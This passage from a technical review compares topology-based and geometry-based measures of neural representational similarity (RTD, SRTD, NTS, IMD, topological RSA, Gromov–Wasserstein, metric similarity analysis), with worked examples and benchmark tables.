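Both networks have the distances 1, 2 and 3, so step 2 divides both matrices by the same number and we can skip it. At α = 1 the union joins input 2 to both 1 and 3, but the first network joins only 1 and 2. The auxiliary graph therefore contains a loop through O, A₂, B₂, B₃ and A₃. At α = 2 the first network also joins 2 and 3, which adds edges from A₂ to A₃ and B₃. Three filled triangles then cover the loop. The loop's bar runs from 1 to 2, so RTD(w, w̃) = 1. By symmetry, RTD(w̃, w) is also 1.

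The auxiliary graph also detects loops that are present in the union but absent from the first network. Finding them takes a lot of computation because the method has to handle triangles as well as edges, and 500 points have 20.7 million possible triangles. RTD is therefore averaged by default over ten random subsets of 500 inputs each, as Klabunde and colleagues report.

### RTD-lite and the loops it misses

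Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025), in *RTD-Lite*, drop the loops and keep only the clusters. This simplifies the calculation because of a classical fact about minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of edges that connects all the points with the smallest total length. As α grows, clusters merge exactly at the lengths of the tree's edges, so the total length of the tree, written MST, equals the total length of the finite cluster bars. For the eight points on the circle it is 7 × 0.77, or 5.36. RTD-lite is

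RTD-lite(w, w̃) = MST(w) − MST(min(w, w̃)).

For the three inputs, the tree for w has edges of length 1 and 2, and the tree for the minimum has two edges of length 1. RTD-lite is therefore 3 − 2 = 1, and it is also 1 in the other direction. The formula adds up, over all thresholds, how many more clusters the first network has than the union.

Tulchinskii and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers the separate bars. Each bar begins at the distance where two clusters merge in the union and ends at the distance where the first network connects them. In the example, one bar runs from 1 to 1 and has no length, and the other runs from 1 to 2. The second bar traces the difference to input 3, which joins the rest at distance 2 in the first network but at distance 1 in the union.

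The amount of computation needed for the sum grows only with the square of the number of inputs. Tulchinskii and colleagues could run RTD-lite on 50,000 images, where full RTD ran out of memory.

RTD-lite doesn't detect a difference that consists only of a loop. Suppose one network places the eight angles on the circle and another places them along a line, with the same distance of 0.77 between neighbours. At every threshold, both networks and their union have the same number of clusters, so RTD-lite without quantile scaling is 0 in both directions. Full RTD from the line to the circle is 1.08, the length of the circle's loop bar. With the scaling, RTD-lite from the circle to the line rises to 1.28, but this increase comes from the scaling, not the loop. The line is longer, so its quantile is larger, and dividing by it brings neighbouring points closer together than they are on the scaled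 circle.

RTD-lite can also miss a large change in which inputs occupy which points. In an earlier example, every input moved to the point at three times its angle, and CCA and linear CKA both fell to 0, their lowest value. RTD-lite is also 0, but it is a distance, so 0 means a perfect match. In both arrangements, each point's nearest neighbours are 0.38 away (after scaling), and all eight points merge into one cluster at that threshold. They merge at the same threshold in the union, so there is no delay to measure.

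Full RTD does detect this change. At a threshold of 0.38, the union joins each input to four others instead of two. This produces nine independent loops, while each network alone has one. The eight extra loops last until 0.71, and RTD is 2.60 in each direction.

### Using the maximum, or only the order

Another weakness of both RTD and RTD-lite is that their value can depend on the direction of comparison. If every distance in w̃ is smaller than the corresponding distance in w, then min(w, w̃) is w̃, so RTD(w̃, w) is 0 no matter how much the two networks differ. Averaging the two directions makes the value symmetric, but the average still includes this 0.

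Wang and Hu therefore compare the minimum with the elementwise maximum, max(w, w̃). Two inputs are close in the maximum only if they are close in both networks, so its graph is the intersection of the two networks' graphs. The symmetric version, SRTD, puts the maximum where RTD has w in the auxiliary graph. Its cheaper form is

SRTD-lite(w, w̃) = MST(max(w, w̃)) − MST(min(w, w̃)).

For the three inputs, the tree for the maximum has two edges of length 2, so SRTD-lite is 4 − 2 = 2. Exchanging the networks changes neither matrix, so there is only one value to compute. Wang and Hu also prove that

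MST(max(w, w̃)) + MST(min(w, w̃)) ≥ MST(w) + MST(w̃).

SRTD-lite is therefore at least the sum of the two RTD-lite values. In the three-input example, it equals the sum.

The next table compares the circle of eight angles with three other encodings, after scaling each distance matrix by its 0.9 quantile. The CKA values come from the first section.

| Second encoding | Linear CKA | RTD-lite, average of both directions | SRTD-lite |
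|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Bent loop | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Circle with each input at three times its angle | 0 | 0 | 2.49 |

SRTD-lite detects the reassigned inputs because no two of them are neighbours in both arrangements, so the intersection connects them only at a larger distance. In the table, the ellipse is closer to the circle than the bent loop is under the two topological measures, but farther under CKA. The minimum spanning trees depend on the gaps between neighbours, and the bend changes those gaps, relative to the shape's overall size, more than the stretch does.

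Sums of bar lengths have no upper limit and tend to grow with the number of inputs. Wang and Hu add that the 0.9-quantile scaling is only a rule of thumb, and that a few very long bars, often from a small number of inputs, can make up most of the total. Their other measure, Normalized Topological Similarity (NTS), avoids these problems by using only the order of the distances.

To compute NTS, find the minimum spanning tree of each network and collect every pair of inputs that is an edge of at least one of the trees. Give each of these core pairs two numbers, one from each network, and compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists. This correlation lies between −1 and 1, and it is 1 when both lists have the same order. There are two versions:

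- NTS-E uses the distance between the two inputs.
- NTS-M uses the threshold at which the two inputs first belong to the same cluster, which is the longest edge on the path between them in the tree.

In the three-input example, both trees consist of the pairs 1–2 and 2–3. The distances are 1 and 2 in the first network and 2 and 1 in the second, so the order is reversed and NTS-E is −1. NTS-M uses the same numbers here and is also −1.

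Squaring every distance would change RTD but not NTS, because squaring preserves the order of the distances. NTS uses only their ranks and ignores their sizes, so it treats two core pairs at distances 1 and 1.01 the same as two at distances 1 and 100. Ranks also change in jumps, so researchers can't use NTS as a training objective. They can use RTD because its bar ends are distances, which gradient descent can adjust.

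### A homeomorphism that counts as a difference

A homeomorphism of the line relates the two networks in the three-input example. It has slope 2 up to 1 and slope 1/2 above 1, so it sends 0, 1 and 3 to 0, 2 and 3. A measure invariant to homeomorphisms would have to give this pair the same score as two identical representations. RTD-lite instead gives 1 in each direction, SRTD-lite gives 2, and NTS takes its lowest possible value.

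The opposite error also occurs. If a third network places inputs 1, 2 and 3 at 1, 0 and 3, the first two inputs swap places. This neither preserves nor reverses the order of the points, so no homeomorphism of the line maps the first network's representation to the third's.

| Comparison with 0, 1, 3 | 0, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Does a homeomorphism of the line relate them? | Yes | No |
| RTD-lite, each direction | 1 | 0 |
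| SRTD-lite | 2 | 1 |
| NTS-E | −1 | 0.5 |
| NTS-M | −1 | 1 |

All four scores rate the third network as closer to the first than the second is. RTD-lite and NTS-M give a perfect match, because inputs 1 and 2 still merge first, at distance 1, and input 3 still joins them at distance 2. Full RTD is also 0, since three points on a line never form a loop. These measures therefore compare which inputs cluster together and at what distance, and do not test whether a continuous map exists.

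Klabunde and colleagues list rotations, reflections, translations and uniform scaling as the transformations that leave RTD unchanged. The first three preserve every distance. Uniform scaling multiplies every distance and the quantile by the same factor, which cancels when RTD divides by the quantile. An invertible linear map can change distances unevenly, as the ellipse shows, so RTD isn't invariant to such maps, or to homeomorphisms in general. Linear CKA has the same invariances, so RTD is no higher on the ladder than CKA, even though its name refers to topology.

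In layers with two or more units, a paired score that was invariant to all homeomorphisms would give every pair of samples from injective encodings the same value. RTD can tell such samples apart only because it lacks that invariance. The word "topology" in its name refers to its use of clusters and loops to summarise distances, not to the differences it ignores.

Unlike linear CKA, RTD can give a perfect score to representations that no rotation, reflection, shift or scaling can match, like the networks with 0, 1, 3 and 1, 0, 3. It ignores any change in distances that doesn't alter how clusters merge or loops form. For example, once two clusters have joined, moving their more distant pairs of points further apart need not affect any bar.

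A low RTD means that groups of inputs form at similar distances in both networks. This does not establish that the representations are homeomorphic, but it does show a similarity in distances that a homeomorphism need not preserve. A high RTD does not show that the topologies differ, because uneven stretching can also raise it.

### Measures that forget which input is where

The Geometry Score and the Multi-Scale Intrinsic Distance (IMD) compare two sets of points without any pairing. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2018), in *Geometry Score*, developed theirs to compare generated images with real ones, where no generated image has a given counterpart. The method counts only loops. For each number k, it measures the share of the range of α during which exactly k loops exist, which Khrulkov and Oseledets call the relative living time of k loops. The score is the sum of the squared differences between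 the two sets:

GS = Σₖ (RLT₁(k) − RLT₂(k))²,

where k runs from 0 to 99 and RLT₁ and RLT₂ are the average living times for the first and second set.

With α running up to the largest distance, the circle of eight angles has one loop for 54% of the range and none for the other 46%. The ellipse has one loop for 14% of the range, two loops for 5% and none for 81%. The squared differences between these shares sum to 0.29. The score therefore distinguishes the circle from the ellipse, even though both curves have one loop and a linear map relates them.

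This calculation uses the Vietoris–Rips rule. The published method saves time by drawing 64 random points as landmarks and using the remaining points to decide which landmarks to join. It repeats this 10,000 times and averages the results. It also stops at a much smaller α, by default 1/128 of the largest distance for 5,000 data points, so the result depends on the chosen range as well as on the data.

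Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and colleagues (2019), in *The Shape of Data*, wanted a measure that responds to both local and global structure, and based IMD on the flow of heat. The method first links each point to its five nearest neighbours. If a unit of heat starts at one node of this graph and spreads along the edges for a time t, some fraction of it is at the starting node at the end. The heat trace adds up these fractions over all nodes:

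hkt(t) = Σᵢ e^(−tλᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix built from the edges. At short times the heat has reached only the closest neighbours, so the trace reflects local structure. At long times it reflects how the whole graph hangs together, and in the limit it equals the number of separate pieces. IMD is the largest weighted gap between the two heat traces:

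IMD = max over t > 0 of e^(−2(t + 1/t)) |hkt₁(t) − hkt₂(t)|.

The weight peaks at t = 1 and is close to zero at t = 0.1 and t = 10, so IMD responds mainly to structure of intermediate size. The number of separate pieces has little direct influence, because the trace gives that number exactly only as t goes to infinity.

IMD uses distances only to decide which points are neighbours, so it tolerates more distortion than RTD. Rolling up a densely sampled flat sheet without stretching it would hardly change the neighbour graph, because most points would keep their nearest neighbours. Stretching does change the graph. If each point links to its two nearest neighbours, the eight angles on the circle form a ring. On the ellipse, the 45° point is closer to the 315° point (1.41) than to the 90° point (1.44), so the graph gains an edge at each end.

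Two different graphs can also have an IMD of 0 if they have the same eigenvalues. A ring of four nodes and a star with one hub and three spokes both have the eigenvalues 0, 1, 1 and 2, so their heat traces are equal at every t, although the ring has a loop and the star has none. Tsitsulin and colleagues present IMD as a lower bound on a stricter distance between shapes, so a value of 0 does not guarantee that the shapes match.

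Like every unpaired measure, IMD and the Geometry Score give a perfect match when two representations contain the same points but assign them to different inputs. In the three-input example, the sets {0, 1, 3} and {0, 2, 3} are mirror images, so any unpaired measure that depends only on distances gives a perfect match, and the difference RTD-lite finds comes entirely from the pairing. Barannikov and colleagues object to the Geometry Score for this reason, since it ignores where in the data the loops lie.

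Ignoring the pairing is appropriate when no pairing exists. Tsitsulin and colleagues, for instance, compared word vectors from languages with different vocabularies.

### Between distances and a neighbour graph

Topological RSA keeps the pairing and lets the researcher choose how much of the distance information to discard. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, start from the table of distances that ordinary RSA uses and apply one function with two thresholds, l and u, to every entry d:

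- GT(d) = 0 if d ≤ l
- GT(d) = (d − l) / (u − l) if l < d < u
- GT(d) = 1 if d ≥ u

The researcher then compares the two transformed tables as in ordinary RSA. If l is 0 and u is the largest distance, the function only rescales the distances, so the result is ordinary RSA. As l and u move closer together, nearly every entry becomes 0 or 1, and the table shows only which inputs are neighbours. If both thresholds are small, it shows which inputs are very close together, and if both are large, it shows which inputs lie at opposite ends of the representation.

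Lin and Kriegeskorte set distances below l to 0 because differences between very small distances may be mostly measurement noise. They set distances above u to 1 because, once a decoder of the activity can distinguish two inputs perfectly, moving them further apart changes little. They also argue that large distances are more likely to vary by accident between brains or between training runs, because a network can move unrelated inputs apart in many directions but can bring related inputs together only by moving one towards the other.

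This argument is plausible for a reader that only has to distinguish inputs, but weaker for tasks where the size of a distance carries information, such as estimating a continuous quantity.

In the three-input example, the distances for the pairs 1–2, 2–3 and 1–3 are (1, 2, 3) in the first network, (2, 1, 3) in the second, and (1, 3, 2) in the third, which swaps the first two inputs. The second and third networks' distances both have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, so ordinary RSA with distances cannot rank the two. With thresholds l = 1 and u = 2, the three lists become (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The correlation with the first network is now −0.5 for the second and 1 for the third. The thresholds make the comparison favour matching clusters, as RTD-lite does, and the second network again gets the lower score, although a homeomorphism of the line relates it to the first.

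Even at the neighbour-graph end, the result depends on distances. No single threshold turns the ellipse into the ring of eight neighbours, because any threshold that joins 45° to 90° also joins 45° to 315°, which is not an edge of the ring. Each threshold graph is one step in the filtration that produces a barcode. Persistent homology uses all thresholds but records only when clusters, loops and voids appear and disappear, whereas topological RSA uses one narrow band of thresholds and records every pair of inputs. Researchers using topological RSA must therefore choose the band. Lin and Kriegeskorte do this empirically, by finding the values of l and u that best match corresponding brain areas in different people, or that best identify which layer of a network produced simulated data.

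## How well do topology-based measures do in tests?

Topology-based measures keep only part of the information in the distances between inputs. To test whether the discarded part is mostly noise or mostly signal, researchers need representations whose similarity they know in advance. They have used brain anatomy, the way they trained the networks, the networks' predictions and the ancestry of language models to establish this similarity.

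### Finding the matching brain area or layer

Topological RSA sets distances below a threshold l to 0 and distances above a threshold u to 1. Lin and Kriegeskorte tested it on fMRI recordings of eight visual brain areas in 24 people looking at 62 pictures of faces, objects and places. For each person and area, they computed the table of distances between the 62 activity patterns, converted the distances to ranks and applied the thresholds. They left one person out, averaged the other 23 people's tables for each area, and assigned each of the left-out person's tables to the area with the closest average. Random guessing would be right one time in eight.

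Accuracy was highest at l = 0.40 and u = 0.65. The thresholds are quantiles, so this setting turns the smallest 40% of distances into 0 and the largest 35% into 1, and about 473 of the 1,891 pairs of pictures keep a value between 0 and 1. But many other settings did about as well, and Lin and Kriegeskorte found no significant difference between nearly binary tables and tables close to the ordinary distance matrix (p = 0.43). Tables with two low thresholds, which record only the closest neighbours, did worse than both (p = 0.005 each).

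Discarding most of the distance information therefore neither improved nor worsened performance in this test. The values 0.40 and 0.65 are not general recommendations, since they are the best of many settings on a single dataset.

The second test used ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier, trained from different random seeds. The task was to identify each layer of a left-out copy from the other nine. Lin and Kriegeskorte added random noise to the distances. Nearly binary tables and ordinary ones did equally well when the noise's standard deviation was below 0.2, but the ordinary ones did better at higher noise levels. This counts against one argument for thresholds, that they suppress measurement noise. A plausible reason is that a small error in a distance near the threshold can flip an entry of a nearly binary table from 0 to 1, but it stays small in an ordinary table.

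Thresholds do help when the difference between two representations is itself topological. Lin and Kriegeskorte built four shapes from 40 stimuli each. Two were figure eights that cross themselves, one flat and one bent. The other two were nearly the same, but their strands narrowly missed each other where the eight would cross. The ordinary distance tables mainly separated flat shapes from bent ones. With thresholds l = 0 and u = 0.075, the tables also separated crossing from non-crossing shapes. In an ideal figure eight, two inputs share the crossing point, so no invertible map can remove this difference. The example is artificial, though, and the study did not look for such a crossing in the brain data or the classifier.

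### A benchmark with built-in answers

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much broader test, covering 24 similarity measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. There is no general ground truth for how similar two representations are, so *ReSi* defines one in two ways.

The first is grounding by prediction. The team trained ten networks that differ only in their random seed, giving 45 pairs. For each pair, they computed the differences in accuracy and in output probabilities. They then calculated the rank correlation between these differences and the representational scores. A good measure should rate two networks as less similar when their predictions differ more.

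The second is grounding by design. The team trained groups of five networks under different conditions, and a measure should rate two networks from the same group as more similar than two from different groups. The groups differed in the share of random labels in the training data, in the reliability of a planted shortcut (such as a coloured dot that gives away an image's class), or in the amount of data augmentation (such as added noise). The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every same-group pair ranks above every mixed pair. With three groups, 30 of the 105 pairs are same-group pairs, so a random ranking scores about 0.3.

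A sixth test, also grounded by design, requires that layers of one network become less similar the further apart they are.

The table gives the results for one network from each domain, in the order graphs (GraphSAGE), text (BERT) and images (ResNet18). Higher values are better throughout.

| Test | CKA | Procrustes | IMD | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference (correlation) | 0.27, −0.06, 0.36 | 0.28, −0.14, 0.21 | 0.37, −0.06, 0.17 | 0.13, 0.05, 0.09 |
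| Output difference (correlation) | 0.58, 0.48, 0.30 | 0.63, 0.40, 0.24 | 0.29, 0.02, −0.11 | −0.14, 0.33, −0.18 |
| Random labels (area) | 0.66, 0.59, 1.00 | 0.43, 0.49, 0.72 | 0.37, 0.47, 1.00 | 0.59, 0.27, 1.00 |
| Shortcuts (area) | 1.00, 0.38, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.43, 1.00 | 0.97, 0.34, 0.67 | 1.00, 0.39, 1.00 |
| Augmentation (area) | 0.75, 0.61, 0.90 | 0.76, 0.52, 0.71 | 0.57, 0.30, 0.56 | 1.00, 0.38, 0.57 |
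| Layer order (correlation) | 0.89, 0.96, 0.87 | 0.98, 0.99, 0.55 | 0.82, 0.54, 0.00 | 0.98, 0.39, 0.97 |

RTD scores higher than CKA in 5 of these 18 comparisons, ties in 3 and scores lower in 10. IMD, which does not track which point comes from which input, scores higher than CKA once. Across the whole benchmark, Klabunde and colleagues conclude that measures based on topology tend to do worse than those based on alignment, distance tables or nearest neighbours. No measure ranks first on text, images and graphs alike. CKA ranks first on text, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs.

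The best measure on images was Jaccard similarity, which compares the sets of each input's nearest neighbours in the two networks. It discards the sizes of distances, so ignoring much of the geometry can help. But it doesn't use barcodes or spanning trees.

RTD's best result is on the augmentation test with CIFAR-100's small photographs, where it averaged 0.98 over five convolutional networks, against 0.67 for CKA. CKA did better with the same five architectures on ImageNet's larger photographs, scoring 0.81 against 0.71 for RTD. RTD's success on CIFAR-100 may have little to do with clusters or loops, because the average angle between the vectors and their mean was enough to separate the groups perfectly for four of the five networks.

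*From Layers to Networks* (Khandaita and Gerken, May 2026) compares its own new measures with the same baselines on the two prediction tests. It uses the benchmark's released models and code, and its baseline figures match the original ones wherever both are available, so those figures aren't an independent replication. The main comparison covers eight settings, with two language models and four image classifiers.

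| Measure | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| RTD | −0.20 | 0.33 |
| IMD | −0.17 | 0.31 |
| CKA | −0.20 | 0.52 |
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.46 |

With 45 pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to be statistically significant. RTD's correlation does so in two of the eight settings, both with language models. On the image classifiers, it stays between −0.20 and 0.09. CKA is no better on some of these classifiers, and its lead comes mostly from the language models. RTD's correlations vary even more on Cora, a small citation graph, where Klabunde and colleagues found values from −0.44 to 0.54, depending on the architecture and on whether they used accuracy or output probabilities.

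Khandaita and Gerken reached 0.74 in one language-model setting with a measure that combines several layers of each network, but they chose the layers separately for each test. The other measures all use only the last hidden layer, and the result still suggests that this may be why they score low.

A weak correlation with predictions is also not conclusive evidence against a measure. Two networks can arrange their inputs differently and still give the same answers, because each has its own final classifier.

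### Convolutional layers and language-model families

Wang and Hu designed SRTD, which compares the pairs of inputs close in either network with those close in both, and NTS, which compares the order in which inputs merge into clusters. In their first test, they compared a single cluster of 300 points with versions split into 2 to 12 clusters. Dissimilarity should rise with the number of clusters, and it did under SRTD and NTS, but it hardly changed under CKA and fell under RTD-lite. Full RTD depended heavily on the direction of comparison, with its two directed values differing by 13.1 for 2 clusters and by 7.7 for 12.

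They then trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and compared all eight layers across the 45 pairs of networks, using 5,000 test images. Under both CKA and NTS, similarity between layers fell smoothly with distance in depth. SRTD-lite gave an irregular pattern, in which layer 1 could be closer to layer 8 than layer 4 was. NTS and SRTD-lite both showed a sharp break at the final pooling layer, where the network averages its features over the whole image, but CKA did not.

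The break matches a real change in operation. But the experiment has no independent standard for how different the pooled layer should be, so it can't show that the topological measures are right and CKA is wrong.

The irregular pattern of SRTD-lite seems to conflict with ReSi, where RTD ordered layers well. On CIFAR-100, RTD's average correlation with layer distance over seven architectures was 0.86, compared with 0.68 for CKA. The most likely explanation is that ReSi compares the layers of a single network, while Wang and Hu compare layers across separately trained networks, so differences between seeds also affect their scores. RTD also takes loops into account, while SRTD-lite considers only clusters. Even within single networks, RTD did worse than CKA on ImageNet (0.78 compared with 0.92).

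For language models, Wang and Hu took the last token's vector at every layer for 1,000 question–answer pairs from each of two datasets. When they compared the layers within each model, NTS gave similar patterns for models of the same family, including Qwen, Llama, Baichuan and InternLM. CKA did so consistently only for InternLM. In Llama models, nearly all CKA scores were close to the maximum.

They also compared 17 models with each other at the sixth layer. CKA gave most pairs outside the Llama family a score above 0.8, so it could hardly separate Qwen from Mistral or InternLM. NTS scores were more spread out. The two measures differed most strikingly on a DeepSeek-R1 model made by distillation, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on another model's outputs. CKA rated this model as unlike the Qwen2.5 family, but it was rated as very similar by the version of NTS that directly ranks distances.

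This result makes NTS promising for tracing where a model came from, but it is weaker evidence about measures in general. Wang and Hu chose the sixth layer because it separated the models best, and they standardised the activations before computing NTS, which changes the distances it ranks. They also judged the result from the pattern of scores, without a ranking test like ReSi's. And CKA may not have been wrong about the DeepSeek model. Distillation may have rearranged its distances, in which case both measures are correct but measure different properties.

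### Sample size, scale and cost

Wang and Hu attribute the irregular layer pattern of SRTD-lite to its summed bar lengths, which depend on sample size and scale. The 0.9 quantile only partly corrects for this, so they propose NTS.

With 5,000 images, however, NTS uses at most 9,998 of the about 12.5 million pairs, namely the edges of the two spanning trees. These are mostly short distances, which noise affects most. In Lin and Kriegeskorte's fMRI test, tables that kept only the closest neighbours were the least accurate, which is a reason to check NTS on noisy recordings before relying on it there.

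A few long bars can dominate the total, which is a defect in a summary score, but those bars can be useful for diagnosis. A researcher can trace each long bar in SRTD to particular inputs and look at what those inputs have in common.

Lin and Kriegeskorte also point out that the choice of inputs can affect topological descriptions more than it affects ordinary distances. For example, adding one stimulus can open a shortcut that changes the path length between two others, while their straight-line distance stays the same. They warn against choosing l and u using the same data that will provide the final result. Researchers can instead set them on separate data, or try a few settings and correct for multiple tests.

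Topology-based measures can also be slow. The table gives the average seconds per comparison in ReSi. The comparisons ran on different machines and with different numbers of inputs, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Network | CKA | Procrustes | IMD | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.1 | 0.8 | 164 | 287 |
| ResNet18 | 5 | 0.3 | 742 | 14 |
| ResNet101 | 110 | 5 | 4,232 | 29 |

IMD needed more than an hour per comparison on ResNet101. RTD was over 2,000 times slower than CKA on BERT but faster on ResNet101, so it is not always prohibitively slow.

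The versions based on spanning trees reduce the computation further. Wang and Hu timed three of them on 5,000 to 30,000 inputs. NTS was the fastest and RTD-lite the slowest, because RTD-lite computes three trees and NTS only two. All of them still need the full table of distances, which has 900 million entries for 30,000 inputs.

### The arrangement of the units

All these tests compare how networks arrange their inputs. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues instead looked at how networks arrange their units. They treated each unit as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the stimuli, so the points correspond to the columns of the activation matrix instead of its rows. They called this cloud of points the encoding manifold. Its shape can differ greatly between systems. In the mouse retina, cells form separate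 clusters that match known cell types, while in the primary visual cortex they form a continuum.

To compare two such clouds, the team use the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. Units in different networks have no given counterparts, so the distance has to find the best matching itself. Let C(i, i′) be the distance between points i and i′ of the first cloud, and D(j, j′) the distance between points j and j′ of the second. A matching π spreads the weight of each point in the first cloud over the points of the second, and π(i, j) is the weight that goes from i to j. The distance is

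GW = √( min over π of Σ |C(i, i′) − D(j, j′)|² π(i, j) π(i′, j′) ),

where the sum runs over all i, i′, j and j′. It is 0 if some matching preserves all distances. For two points that are 1 apart and two points that are 3 apart, with equal weights, the best matching sends each point to one partner, and GW is √2, or about 1.41. The team convert the distance to a similarity that is 1 for identical shapes and 0 for a shape as far from the original as a single point is.

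They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and added a penalty that pushes units to specialise in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. The table gives the results for 20 ordinary and 20 clustered networks. The first four rows show similarities to ordinary networks.

| | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
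| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity of the units | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 0.318 | 0.282 |

The differences in the first three rows are not statistically significant, but those in the other two are. The clustered networks also relied on more separate sets of units for different digits.

The standard scores stay the same because they are invariant to rotations, which preserve distances between inputs but can change distances between units. Suppose two units give input A the vector (2, 0) and input B the vector (0, 1). The two inputs are 2.24 apart, and so are the two units when each is represented by its responses to A and B. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the inputs are still 2.24 apart, but the units are only 1.41 apart. CKA and Procrustes distance can therefore miss a change in how the representation is divided among units, as can RTD, SRTD, NTS and IMD when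 they use Euclidean distances between inputs. The experiment supports measuring the units as well, but not choosing those topological measures over CKA.

It is less clear how much the difference between units matters. The training penalty acted directly on the clustering of units, so a drop in their similarity was expected. The independent evidence that the two kinds of network behave differently is their accuracy on blurred digits, which differs by less than four percentage points.

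Bertram and colleagues also selected subsets of neurons from recordings of the mouse retina and visual cortex, some spread evenly across the whole cloud of neurons and others drawn from a few tight neighbourhoods. For both kinds of subset, RSA and CKA scores against the full population stayed close to their maximum, often with 5% of the neurons. Gromov–Wasserstein similarity distinguished the two kinds in every system. An ordinary measure, the accuracy of a classifier that labels each stimulus by its nearest neighbours, could also distinguish them. It fell from 0.80 to 0.20 for one set of cortical recordings.

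## What does comparing distances along the manifold add?

The measures in the last two sections start from straight-line distances between activation vectors. A measure can instead use the length of the shortest path between them along the surface that the vectors form. Two representations then count as the same if one can be bent into the other without stretching. This standard is looser than allowing only rotations, which can't bend the surface, and stricter than allowing every diffeomorphism, which can stretch it by any amount.

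### A flat sheet and a rolled one

Suppose two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, describe an input. One network with three units lays the inputs out as a flat sheet, and another rolls the same sheet k times around a cylinder:

- flat: (kπx₁, x₂, 0)
- rolled: (cos kπx₁, sin kπx₁, x₂)

Rolling up a sheet of paper brings distant points close together, but it doesn't change the length of any line drawn on the paper or the angle between two lines. These lengths and angles are part of the sheet's intrinsic geometry, while the positions of points and the straight-line distances between them are part of its extrinsic geometry.

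Cayco Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds*, use this pair to show how much comparisons based on the two geometries can differ. For many evenly spread inputs and k turns, a Procrustes distance that allows rescaling and runs from 0 to 1 equals √(1 − 4/(k²π² + 1)), which is 0.79 for one turn, 0.95 for two and 0.99 for five. The intrinsic geometry is the same for every k.

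The rolled network also merges inputs. With two turns, x₁ and x₁ + 1 give the same vector, so no invertible map relates the two representations. An intrinsic comparison still gives a perfect match, because lengths along a surface depend only on the geometry of each small patch, and rolling leaves every patch undistorted. A spiral roll whose layers never touch has the same intrinsic geometry but merges no inputs.

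### The pullback metric

To compute lengths along the surface, start with the Jacobian J of the encoding. It has one row per unit and one column per input coordinate, and each entry gives the rate at which that unit's activation changes with that coordinate. A small step v in the inputs moves the representation by Jv, and the squared length of this movement is

(Jv)ᵀ(Jv) = vᵀJᵀJv = vᵀGv, where G = JᵀJ.

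The matrix G is the pullback metric, which measures a small step in the input by the length of the movement it causes in activation space. For two steps u and v, uᵀGv is the dot product of the resulting movements, so G also determines angles. The length of a path is the sum of √(vᵀGv) over its small steps, and the shortest path between two inputs is a geodesic.

For the rolled sheet, the columns of J are (−kπ sin kπx₁, kπ cos kπx₁, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their squared lengths are k²π² and 1, and their dot product is 0, so G is the diagonal matrix diag(k²π², 1). For the flat sheet, the columns are (kπ, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which give the same G.

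The size of G is the number of input coordinates, whatever the layer's width, so one can compare layers of different widths without padding.

### Metric similarity analysis

Cayco Gajic and Pellegrino turn the pullback metric into a paired distance between two networks, called metric similarity analysis (MSA).

1. At an input p, compute the metrics G and G′ of the two networks.
2. Solve Gv = λG′v. The solutions λ are the generalised eigenvalues. Each one is the squared length of the step v in the first network divided by its squared length in the second. The largest and smallest λ are the extremes of this ratio over all directions.
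3. Compute the spectral ratio, 1 − √(λ_min/λ_max).
4. Average the spectral ratio over the inputs, weighting each region by its area on the input manifold.

If G = diag(4, 1) and G′ is the identity matrix, the generalised eigenvalues are 4 and 1, and the spectral ratio is 1 − √(1/4) = 0.5. Relative to the second network, the first doubles lengths in one direction and leaves them unchanged in the perpendicular direction. The table gives further cases.

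| G | G′ | Generalised eigenvalues | Spectral ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(4, 1) | diag(1, 1) | 4 and 1 | 0.5 |
| diag(4, 4) | diag(1, 1) | 4 and 4 | 0 |
| diag(4, 1) | diag(1, 4) | 4 and 1/4 | 0.75 |
| diag(4, 0) | diag(1, 1) | 4 and 0 | 1 |

The spectral ratio satisfies the triangle inequality. The similarity is 1 minus the spectral ratio. If the similarity is s between G and G′ and t between G′ and G″, then it is at least st between G and G″, because the length ratios multiply. The spectral ratio between G and G″ is therefore at most 1 − st. This is no more than (1 − s) + (1 − t), the sum of the other two spectral ratios, because the difference is (1 − s)(1 − t), which is never negative.

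The spectral ratio also has a statistical meaning if both layers have the same small Gaussian noise in every unit. G is then proportional to the Fisher information, which limits how precisely anyone can estimate the input from the activations. The generalised eigenvalues show how one network's precision relative to the other's varies across input directions. A spectral ratio of 0 means that this relative precision is the same in every direction.

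### Which transformations MSA ignores

Rotating or reflecting either network's activations multiplies its J by an orthogonal matrix Q, and shifting them leaves J unchanged. Because JᵀQᵀQJ = JᵀJ, MSA is invariant to all three, and also to any bending that preserves lengths along the surface.

MSA is also invariant to a change of coordinates on the inputs. If K is the Jacobian of the change, the two metrics become KᵀGK and KᵀG′K. The equation KᵀGKv = λKᵀG′Kv has the same solutions λ as the original equation because K is invertible. The score therefore doesn't depend on whether a researcher measures an angle in degrees or on some nonlinear scale.

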